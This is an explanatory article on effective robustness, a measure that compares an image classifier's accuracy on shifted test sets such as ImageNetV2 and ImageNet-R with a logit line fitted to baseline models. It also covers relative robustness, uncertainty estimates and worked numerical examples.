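# Effective robustness: measuring accuracy under distribution shift against a fitted baseline

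## Accuracy before and after a distribution shift

Effective robustness measures how well a machine learning model handles data unlike its training data, after accounting for its accuracy on ordinary data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Effective robustness is the model's accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures minus the accuracy that a line fitted to many other models predicts for it. Researchers wanted such a measure because of how they test classifiers and because two replication studies, in 2018 and 2019, found this linear pattern.

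Developers fit a classifier to a training set, a large collection of correctly labelled pictures. They then report its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled pictures not used in the fitting. The test set matters only as a sample of the pictures the classifier will label later. If it comes from the same source as those later pictures, and nobody chose the classifier for its score on that test set, sampling theory implies that the classifier's accuracy on the two will be close. With 10,000 test pictures, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way.

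A distribution shift is a difference between the source of a model's training data and the source of the data on which it has to work. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a kitchen robot that moves to another home and satellite-image software that has to handle next year's images. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on a test set drawn in the same way as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set that someone has collected or altered so that it differs from the training data. With real datasets, the ID label is partly a convention. Researchers count accuracy on the standard test set of the image dataset ImageNet as ID accuracy, even though the test pictures came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr and the training pictures came from several search engines.

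Taori and colleagues divide shifts into synthetic ones, which people create by modifying existing pictures to test robustness, and natural ones, where the pictures are unmodified and the difference comes from how people collected them. ImageNet-C, a common synthetic example, applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test pictures, each at five strengths. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists the corruptions, which range from Gaussian noise and motion blur to fog and JPEG compression. Synthetic shifts are precisely defined and easy to apply to any picture. Nobody can write down exactly what changed in a natural shift, which makes it harder to study but closer to what happens when people use a model.

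### The standard test sets and their shifted versions

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. One is CIFAR-10, published in 2009, which has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck) with 6,000 colour pictures in each. Every picture is 32 by 32 pixels. Of the 60,000 pictures, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. The dataset's makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails under about 75,000 search keywords, and paid students to pick out the ones that matched their labels.

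The 2012 competition version of ImageNet is much larger, with 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation pictures. The organisers never released the labels of the competition test set, so most papers report accuracy on the validation pictures, which serve as the ID test set.

The shifted sets that recur in the literature are these:

- CIFAR-10.1: about 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, which Benjamin Recht and co-authors selected by repeating the CIFAR-10 procedure.
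- CIFAR-10.2: a second reproduction of CIFAR-10, on which Miller and colleagues evaluated 1,060 models.
- ImageNetV2: 10,000 new Flickr pictures, ten per class, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10.1.
- ObjectNet: 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with rotation, background and viewpoint assigned at random. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, measured a 40–45% drop in performance on it.
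- ImageNet-R: 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
- ImageNet-Sketch: over 50,000 hand-drawn sketches covering all the ImageNet classes, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because a widely used network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.

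Several of these sets cover only some of the ImageNet classes. ObjectNet, for example, has 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. Taori and colleagues compute ID accuracy on ImageNet pictures of the shared classes only, because otherwise the effect of different classes could be mistaken for the effect of different pictures. ImageNet-A contains unedited pictures, like the other natural shifts, but they were selected because a model misclassified them. Taori and colleagues put it in a separate category, "adversarially filtered".

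### Two replications

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht et al., 2018) tested whether published accuracies reflected adaptation to the CIFAR-10 test set. Researchers had been tuning their models against the same 10,000 test images for years, so the models might do much worse on new images of the same kind.

To find out, they made a new test set following the original procedure. Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact duplicate in Tiny Images, which let them recover its keyword. The keywords mattered because the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a set made up mostly of passenger jets would have been a poor match. One author took the role of the student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates from the pictures not used in CIFAR-10. A second author removed the unclear ones. They then drew about 2,000 at random in the original keyword proportions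 and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures. They ran no classifier on any of the new pictures until the set was finished.

A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) added the ImageNet replication and more CIFAR-10 models. The team searched Flickr for the names of each class, mostly among pictures from the year after the original collection ended, and gathered 208,145 candidates. At least ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each candidate. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its class. The team included original validation pictures in the same tasks so they could match the new set to the old one class by class. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new pictures and 0.71 for the old. Finally, the team looked at every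 picture themselves and replaced wrong or duplicate ones over 33 rounds.

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results from Recht and colleagues.

| Model | Original test set (%) | New test set (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 to 1 |
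| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 to 14 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 to 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (32k) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 to 34 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |

The ranking hardly moved. Among the 34 CIFAR-10 models none changed by more than four places. What is more, the points lay close to a straight line when the authors plotted new accuracy against old. In percentages, the fitted lines were:

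- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-110 the first formula gives 85.3%, and the measured value was 85.2%. For ResNet-152 the second gives 66.7%, against a measured 67.0%. (Over a wide range of accuracies the fit is better on stretched axes, a choice with consequences of its own.)

Both slopes are greater than 1, which is the main evidence against the original suspicion that researchers had been adapting their models to the old test images. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. Such adaptation should have made the gains of later, more heavily tuned models shrink or vanish on the new set. Recht and colleagues concede that this test would miss one form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new set by about the same amount.

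Other explanations account for little of the drop in accuracy. Chance is too small an effect, since a 99.99% confidence interval on the ImageNet set extends only two points either way. Near-duplicates of training pictures in the old CIFAR-10 test set explain at most one point, and retuning a model's training settings raised its accuracy on the new set only from 85.3% to 85.8%. The remaining candidate is the shift itself, and an experiment with the ImageNet pictures makes that plausible. The authors built two easier test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. The first used pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, averaging 0.85, and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average. The second used the most frequently selected pictures, averaging 0.93, and raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while the matched set lowered it by 11.8. All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures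 of the same classes from the same website, and the models lie near a line on all three.

The true size of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 is open to dispute. Engstrom and co-authors found statistical bias in how the replication matched selection frequencies. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Engstrom's group estimated that correcting for this bias leaves a drop of only 3.6%. If so, ImageNetV2 is a noticeably harder sample than its makers intended. That would matter a great deal for judging whether ImageNet accuracies are trustworthy, but it matters less for comparing models, because a drop shared by all of them shifts the fitted line and leaves their positions relative to it much the same.

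The new pictures do not seem harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for models, 500 old and 115 new, and averaged 0.8 points better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues call this small experiment preliminary. For ImageNet, Taori and colleagues cite later work in which people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original pictures. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be equally accurate on both sets, but none of the models in the replications came close.

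### Separating robustness from accuracy

In the replications, OOD accuracy rises whenever ID accuracy does. A new training technique can therefore raise OOD accuracy just by making a better classifier, so higher OOD accuracy alone doesn't show that the technique makes models robust.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but it lost 14 points to the shift while the first lost 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust. The first model's OOD accuracy is lower because it started ten points behind.

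Comparing the drops in accuracy also fails. In the CIFAR-10 replication, the random-features model dropped 15.4 points and the Wide ResNet 6.2, yet both are within half a point of the same line. The Wide ResNet's smaller drop is what one should expect given its ID accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues' ImageNet-R results are a more extreme case. The accuracies below are calculated from their published error rates, with ID accuracy measured on the same 200 classes.

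| Model | ID accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 |

Adversarial training, which fits the model to pictures with small worst-case alterations, gives the smallest drop in the table. It also gives the lowest accuracy on both test sets, so the small drop is no reason to choose it for classifying pictures such as cartoons. With DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of distorting the training pictures, ID accuracy stays within 0.1 points of the plain ResNet-50's and OOD accuracy rises by 10.7 points, so the gain cannot come from better ID accuracy. The result for the larger network, ResNet-152, is harder to interpret, and cases like it are common. It gains 1.1 points in ID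 accuracy and 5.2 in OOD accuracy. It may be more robust, or any model that improves by 1.1 points at this level may gain about 5 on ImageNet-R. Telling which is true requires the OOD accuracy of many other models with similar ID accuracy.

The fitted line supplies that comparison. If the shift in the two-model example were the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the line fitted by Recht and colleagues would predict about 69% accuracy under the shift for a model with 80% ID accuracy, so 75% would be surprisingly good. The line would predict about 80% for a model with 90% ID accuracy, if extended slightly beyond the best model in their study, so 76% would be disappointing. On CIFAR-10, they also tested an adversarially trained model, which people might have expected to withstand the new pictures better than others. It fell almost exactly on the line, so it was about as accurate on the new pictures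 as an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy, whatever protection its training gave against deliberate tampering. Effective robustness expresses this comparison as a number, which shows whether a model does better under the shift than its ID accuracy predicts.

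## How effective robustness is calculated

Taori and colleagues write the expected OOD accuracy as a function β, the baseline, which turns an ID accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy. The effective robustness ρ of a model f is then

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

in percentage points. It is zero for a model on the fitted line, positive above the line and negative below it. Nearly all the work goes into finding β:

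1. Match the classes of the two test sets.
2. Measure the ID and OOD accuracy of every baseline model. (The 2020 baseline has 78 models, all trained on ImageNet alone with no technique aimed at robustness.)
3. Convert every accuracy to its logit, a stretched scale defined below.
4. Fit a straight line to the logits by least squares.
5. Put the ID accuracy of the model under study into the line, and convert the result back to an ordinary accuracy.
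6. Subtract this prediction from the model's measured OOD accuracy.

### Matching the classes

An ImageNet classifier scores each picture on 1,000 labels and returns the label with the highest score. ImageNetV2 uses the same 1,000 labels, so they don't need to be matched to ImageNet's. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so researchers drop the ImageNet pictures outside those classes and take the classifier's highest-scoring label among the 113. Having fewer permitted answers makes the task easier. On ImageNet-A, which has 200 classes, random guessing gives 0.5% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 labels.

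Matching makes a large difference for two other test sets in the study, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which consist of single frames from videos. Their labels are broad groups of ImageNet classes, 30 in the first set and 24 in the second. Telling so few groups apart is easy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so nearly all the ID accuracies in the plots are above 93%.

Taori and colleagues also plotted their results with ID accuracy on all 1,000 classes, to show that the matching does not skew them. Mistakes at this step can still affect the ρ of particular models. *imagenet testbed*, the study's public code and data repository, lists two corrections from 2021. The first concerned the class-matched ImageNet accuracies for ObjectNet, which the old code had recorded about 1% too low. An error that all models share does little harm, because the fitted line moves along with the points. But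 if someone measures a new model correctly and compares it with the old line, the predicted accuracy is too high and the model looks less robust than it is. The second bug made the YTBB-Robust accuracies erratic for only certain models, and refitting the line cannot correct for that.

### Fitting the line

The logit of an accuracy x, written as a fraction, is

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of a correct answer, so an accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0 and one of 90% has a logit of 2.20. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the best linear fits in their experiments. Other work, such as *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), uses the probit, which stretches the scale in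 a very similar way.

To get back from a logit z to an accuracy one needs the inverse function, called expit:

expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It always returns a value between 0 and 1. A line fitted to plain percentages has no such limit. The ImageNet line of Recht and colleagues, with its slope of 1.11 and offset of −20.2, predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18% on the original test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) writes the baseline as

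β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where w is the slope and b the intercept of the line. Least squares picks the w and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the baseline models and the line as small as possible. If uᵢ is the ID logit of baseline model i, vᵢ its OOD logit, and ū and v̄ are the averages, the solution is

w = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / Σ(uᵢ − ū)²  and  b = v̄ − w · ū

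The fit measures these distances in logits, whereas ρ is in percentage points. A distance of one percentage point is about 0.04 logits when OOD accuracy is near 50% and about 0.21 near 95%, so models with very high or very low OOD accuracy influence the line more than their distance in points would suggest.

Researchers normally fit a separate line for each shifted test set, so a model has one value of ρ per shift. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, instead average each model's accuracy over five shifted versions of ImageNet before fitting. This gives one ρ per model, but it hides differences between shifts, such as when a model does well on sketches and badly on household photographs.

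### A worked example

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fitted their line from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 to the accuracies from the 2019 replication, plus a few weak models. They got w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896.

A model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has odds of a correct answer of 0.76/0.24, or 3.17, and the logarithm of that is 1.153. Multiplying by 0.9225 gives 1.063, and adding −0.4896 gives 0.574. The expit of 0.574 is 0.640, so the line predicts 64.0% accuracy on ImageNetV2. If the model actually scores 67%, its effective robustness is 67.0 − 64.0, or about +3 points, and if it scores 62%, about −2 points.

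The same steps give the predictions for other accuracies:

| ID accuracy (%) | Logit | Predicted OOD logit | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.386 | −1.768 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| 60 | 0.405 | −0.116 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| 76 | 1.153 | 0.574 | 64.0 | 12.0 |
| 90 | 2.197 | 1.537 | 82.3 | 7.7 |

Real models from the replication fall close to these predictions. VGG-19 with batch normalisation, an older network, scores 74.2% on ImageNet and 61.9% on ImageNetV2, exactly as predicted. DenseNet-161 scores 77.1% and 65.3%, also as predicted. The fit is looser at low accuracy. A classifier built on Fisher vectors, a method from before neural networks became standard, scores 35.1% on ImageNet and 24.1% on ImageNetV2, while the line predicts 25.8%.

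A slope of 0.9225 may seem to contradict the replication studies, in which each point gained on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one. The difference lies in the units. In percentage points, the steepness of the curve at ID accuracy x is

w · β(x)(1 − β(x)) / (x(1 − x))

which comes to 0.96 at 60%, 1.17 at 76% and 1.49 at 90%. The slope of 1.11 that Recht and colleagues found in plain percentages is a kind of average of these values over the models they tested.

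On the fitted line, the gap between the two accuracies is widest, at about 13 points, for a model with 64% ID accuracy, and it narrows at higher and lower ID accuracies. Models with equal drops can therefore have quite different values of ρ. For example, a model that drops 9 points from 76% to 67% has a ρ of +3.0, while one that drops 9 points from 90% to 81% has a ρ of −1.3.

Effective robustness, ρ, cannot exceed the accuracy drop predicted by the baseline unless the model does better on the shifted images than on the original ones. The predicted drop is 12.0 points for a model with 76% accuracy on the original images and 7.7 points for one with 90%, so an effective robustness of 2 points recovers a larger share of the drop for the more accurate model.

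### Uncertainty in the accuracies

Both accuracies used to compute ρ are estimates from a limited number of images. Papers in this field usually report Clopper-Pearson intervals for them. This method treats each answer as a coin flip with the same unknown chance of being correct. The 95% interval contains every value of that chance that would produce a count of correct answers at least as high as the observed one at least 2.5% of the time, and a count at least as low at least 2.5% of the time.

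OOD accuracy is measured less precisely than in-distribution accuracy when the shifted test set is smaller, and the uncertainty grows as that set shrinks. For ResNet-152, Recht and colleagues give an interval of 77.9 to 78.7% on the 50,000 original ImageNet images and 66.1 to 67.9% on the 10,000 new ones. ResNet-110's accuracy of 85.2% on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 has an interval of 83.5 to 86.7%. On the 1,109 images of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, an accuracy of 70% is uncertain by nearly three points either way.

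At 76% ID accuracy, the interval is about ±0.9 points for ImageNetV2 and ±0.4 points for ImageNet. The ImageNet error enters ρ through the prediction, where it is multiplied by the line's slope of 1.17. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty in ρ is about ±1 point, not counting any error in the fitted line.

That figure probably overstates the error somewhat for comparisons with the line. Every model labels the same 10,000 pictures, so if the sample happens to be a little too hard, all the accuracies fall, the line falls with them, and ρ barely changes. The remaining error comes from chance differences in how well each model does on the sample relative to the others. In the list that Taori and colleagues published for ImageNetV2, roughly five in six standard models are within half a point of the line, which is closer than independent errors of that size would predict.

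### Uncertainty in the line

Taori and colleagues used a bootstrap to see how much the line depends on which models are in the baseline. They drew models at random from the baseline with replacement and fitted a new line to the draw, repeating this 1,000 times. The spread of these lines gives a 95% confidence region, which they drew as a shaded band around the original line.

Recht and colleagues had done the same with 100,000 draws for their line in plain percentages. For ImageNet they report a slope between 1.07 and 1.19 and an offset between −26.0 and −17.8. The errors in slope and offset largely cancel, since a steeper line comes with a lower offset. For a model with 76% accuracy on the original test set, the prediction is 64.4% with the steepest slope and lowest offset, and 63.5% with the shallowest slope and highest offset. The line is much less certain at accuracies far from those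 of most of the models.

The band shows uncertainty in the position of the fitted line, not the scatter of models around it, so a narrow band can give a false sense of precision. With enough baseline models, the band shrinks towards zero width and ordinary models fall outside it. A model's ρ therefore means little unless the model also stands out from the scatter.

The bootstrap also treats each model as an independent draw from a large population of models, which is far from true. The ImageNet testbed contains the same few designs in many sizes, and related models tend to fall on the same side of the line. The five smallest plain EfficientNets in the baseline, B0 to B4, have values of ρ on ImageNetV2 between −0.79 and −0.24. Six EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, which applies an automatically chosen mix of distortions to the training pictures, are all between +0.14 and +0.32. Four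 plain VGG networks are all slightly negative. Because of this clustering, the 78 models provide less information than 78 unrelated ones would, and the true uncertainty of the line is larger than the band. One remedy would be to draw whole families instead of single models. The bootstrap also assumes that the relationship is a straight line, so it would not reveal a curve.

How closely the models follow the line varies from one shift to another. The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in the OOD logits that the line accounts for. Taori and colleagues report these values:

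| Shifted test set | R² |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.83 |

They attribute the poor fit on YTBB-Robust mainly to its categories, which do not match ImageNet's well, and partly to the small size of the video sets. The narrow range of ID accuracies probably contributes too. The class-matched ID accuracies lie between about 95% and 99%, while the OOD accuracies span about 25 points, so a slight error in a model's ID accuracy produces a large error in its predicted OOD accuracy. The software bug corrected in 2021 may also have added to the scatter, since the published value predates the correction.

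R² has no units and depends on how widely the baseline models are spread, so it cannot be used to judge whether a ρ of one point is unusual. The typical distance between the baseline models and the line is a more useful guide. Singh and colleagues report the mean absolute error of their fits alongside R².

### When half a point is noise

Effective robustness varies between training runs of the same design. The ImageNetV2 list from Taori and colleagues includes five ordinary ResNet-50s trained separately on the standard ImageNet data. Their ID accuracies are within 0.6 points of one another, and nobody did anything to make one more robust than the rest. Their effective robustness is −0.77, −0.56, −0.36, +0.22 and +0.31, a range of over a point with a standard deviation of about half a point. If a new technique moves a single ResNet-50 from −0.4 to +0.1, a different training run could therefore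 have produced the same change.

The choice of line also affects ρ slightly. With the accuracies in the replication study, AlexNet is about 0.2 points above the line from Andreassen and colleagues, but Taori and colleagues list it as 0.28 points below theirs. The two groups used different baseline models, and Taori's group also re-saved the ImageNetV2 images with JPEG settings like those of the original test set. Values of ρ from different papers therefore can't be compared to within a few tenths of a point.

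On ImageNetV2, an effective robustness of half a point for a single model is noise, and one point is borderline. The standard models in the list range from −0.87, for a wide version of ResNet-101, to +1.01, for the 2014 network GoogLeNet, so a value of 2 is clearly outside their range. Half a point can still be meaningful as an average over many separately trained models, each compared with a partner that differs only in the technique under test. The threshold has to be higher on shifts with a looser fit or a smaller test set.

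### Typical values on ImageNetV2

Andreassen and colleagues count effective robustness above one point as high and call models that achieve it "exceedingly rare". About 20 of the 204 models in the 2020 testbed exceed one point on ImageNetV2. Half of them have lower ID accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50, some far lower. A ResNet-50 trained on blurred pictures has a ρ of +1.3 but an ID accuracy of only 31.9%, and the list has no standard models in that region to compare it with. The table gives a selection from Taori and colleagues.

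| Model | Training data or technique | ID accuracy (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.18 | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 82.69 | +1.59 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | JFT-300M | 88.32 | +1.11 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.20 | −0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | standard ImageNet | 76.13 | −0.77 |
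| BiT-M-R101x3 | full ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 84.78 | −1.35 |

The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes has the highest effective robustness in the list. The standard ResNet-50 in the table has almost the same ID accuracy, 0.05 points lower, so the line predicts nearly the same OOD accuracy for both, and errors in the line cancel when the two are compared. The ResNet-152 labels about 290 more of the 10,000 ImageNetV2 pictures correctly, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. This is too large to be explained by the choice of pictures or the fit, but small compared with the drop of about 12 points that is normal for a model of this accuracy.

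Two models in the table used JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, in training. The ResNet-101's effective robustness is −0.23, which is well within the noise, so 300 times the usual amount of training data gave it no measurable effective robustness. The EfficientNet-L2 is at +1.11 because it loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts a loss of 8.6. That prediction is an extrapolation, because the model's ID accuracy is above 84.7%, the highest of any standard model in the list.

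The size of effective robustness values on one shift does not indicate their size on another. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix has essentially no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but Taori and colleagues measured +10.2 for the same model on ImageNet-R. The highest value they found on ImageNet-R was +29.1, for a model trained on extra data. Values on ImageNetV2 cannot get nearly as large, since even a model that lost no accuracy under the shift would reach only about 12 or 13.

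## Relative robustness, a paired comparison with the original model

A technique can lift a model above the fitted line and still make it less accurate on both test sets. The ResNet-50 trained on blurred pictures is an extreme case. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is +1.3 points, but it labels only about 25% of that test set correctly, compared with about 64% for an ordinary ResNet-50 from the same study.

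Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. If someone modifies a model f and gets a model f′, the relative robustness of f′ is

τ(f′) = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f

in percentage points. For the blur-trained ResNet-50, τ is roughly −39. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) gives a similar warning about the plain gap between ID and OOD accuracy, which can shrink while both accuracies fall.

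Relative robustness needs no fitted line, so the choice of baseline models cannot affect it. But it doesn't separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, which ρ is designed to do.

### How ρ and τ fit together

Each model's OOD accuracy is the baseline's prediction plus the model's effective robustness. Subtracting one model from the other gives

τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(x′) − β(x)]

where x and x′ are the ID accuracies of f and f′. The first bracket is the change in effective robustness, and the second is the change in OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the change in ID accuracy. If a technique lowers ID accuracy, it has to raise ρ by more than the predicted loss before OOD accuracy improves at all. With the ImageNetV2 line from the worked example, a fall in ID accuracy from 76% to 70% lowers the prediction from 64.0% to 57.2%. The technique would have to add 6.8 points of effective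 robustness just to break even, and the highest value of any model in the 2020 list is 2.09.

The table uses the same line and an original model that lies exactly on it, with 76% ID and 64.0% OOD accuracy. The four modified models are invented.

| Signs | ID accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD (%) | Actual OOD (%) | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ positive, τ positive | 78 | 66.3 | 69.0 | +2.7 | +5.0 |
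| ρ positive, τ negative | 70 | 57.2 | 60.0 | +2.8 | −4.0 |
| ρ negative, τ positive | 80 | 68.8 | 66.0 | −2.8 | +2.0 |
| ρ negative, τ negative | 74 | 61.7 | 60.0 | −1.7 | −4.0 |

Taori and colleagues call a robustness technique useful only if both effective robustness and relative robustness are positive. The models with 70% and 74% ID accuracy have the same τ because they are equally bad replacements for the original on the shifted pictures. A researcher might still care about the 70% model, because it does better on those pictures than ordinary models with the same ID accuracy, and a later version of the technique might keep that advantage without losing ID accuracy.

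The model with 80% ID accuracy is a better classifier than the original, but it isn't evidence of robustness, because an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would do even better under the shift. A real example from the 2020 list is a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another. Its ID accuracy is 78.6%. On ImageNetV2 its ρ is −1.1, but its τ compared with the standard ResNet-50 works out to about +2.6.

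### Adversarial training on video frames

Adversarial training, which fits models to pictures with small worst-case changes, gives the clearest examples of ρ and τ having opposite signs.

The examples come from what Taori and colleagues call consistency shifts. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain a chosen "anchor" frame from each video and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to people. ID accuracy here is accuracy on the anchor frames. For OOD accuracy, a model is counted as wrong if it misclassifies the anchor or any of its neighbours.

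| Average (points) | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, all adversarially trained models | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| ρ, ResNet-50 versions only | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| τ, ResNet-50 versions only | −8.5 | −0.7 |

The larger averages of ρ include other architectures, so only the ResNet-50 figures are comparable with τ. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ρ and τ for ResNet-50 differ by 12.8 points. If the plain ResNet-50 is close to the fitted line, this difference is how much adversarial training lowered the predicted accuracy by making the model less accurate on the anchor frames. On YTBB-Robust the difference is 4.6 points, and some of the adversarially trained models there do have positive τ.

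It makes sense that these models have high ρ, because neighbouring frames differ by small changes and the models were trained on small changes. But the test also rewards consistent predictions, whether or not they are correct. A classifier that gave every frame the same label would lose no accuracy between the anchor frames and the worst frames, but it would be useless. τ reveals this problem because it compares the model with the original model, which people could have used instead.

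ρ and τ can also rank techniques differently when both are positive. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on altered pictures and tested them on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames alone, this time with ImageNet as the ID test set. For comparison, a plain ResNet-50 has an ImageNet accuracy of about 76%.

| Alteration of the training pictures | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 63.3 | +6.9 | +1.8 |
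| Pixelation | 68.5 | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7 | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| JPEG compression | 73.6 | +5.4 | +6.3 |

Greyscale training has the highest ρ and the lowest τ, because it lowers ID accuracy the most. Pixelation and JPEG training have the same ρ, but JPEG training raises accuracy on the video frames by over four points more. I would not draw strong conclusions from these figures, though.

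The fit on YTBB-Robust is loose, and the values predate the 2021 software correction. On ImageNetV2, the same five models have ρ values between −0.2 and +1.2.

### Cartoons and other renditions

On ImageNet-R, adversarial training can improve both measures. One model combines it with feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth the network's intermediate signals, and has a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7. Most of the gap between ρ and τ probably reflects lost ID accuracy, since the denoising models in the testbed reach only 65% and 68% on ImageNet.

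Adversarial training doesn't reliably give a positive τ even here. In the ImageNet-R results of Hendrycks and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a τ of −4.7, and the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has a τ of +10.7. The DeepAugment and AugMix model's ρ of +10.2 is less than half that of the denoising model, but its τ is nearly twice as large. Taori and colleagues write that no model achieves both large effective and large relative robustness. That fairly summarizes their main test sets, but the DeepAugment and AugMix model looks like an exception on ImageNet-R.

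The most accurate model on ImageNet-R without extra training data scores 57.8% but has a lower ρ than either, at +7.5. It uses AdvProp, which trains on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones. It also starts from EfficientNet, a more accurate design than ResNet-50, so subtracting a ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.8% would attribute EfficientNet's advantages to AdvProp.

### What makes a fair pair

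Ideally, the original and modified models share their architecture, training data and training budget, and differ only in the technique under test. The budget includes the effort of tuning each model's settings. Any other difference between the two models also contributes to τ.

Even when the two models are perfectly matched, their accuracies can differ by chance from one training run to another. The ImageNetV2 accuracies of the five ordinary ResNet-50s in the 2020 list span about half a point, so τ can change by that much depending on which of them is used as the original.

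The limited number of test pictures matters less than one might expect, because both models label the same ones. Suppose that, of n pictures, b are right only for the modified model and c only for the original. Then τ is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 10,000 pictures, b = 800 and c = 500, τ is 3.0 points with a 95% interval of about ±0.7 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the interval to about ±1.3 points.

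A difference in training time can create a robustness gap by itself. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, found this with small vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and calculate how much each patch should draw on the others. Some of the models learned to copy these "attention" patterns from a pretrained teacher, while others started from the teacher's weights. The copying models looked less robust at first. But the stopping rule used only ID accuracy, and it had ended runs of the same kind as much as 145 epochs (passes through the training data) apart. When Ponnock reran the copying models to the end of their schedules, in two of three cases the gap fell below a threshold set in advance.

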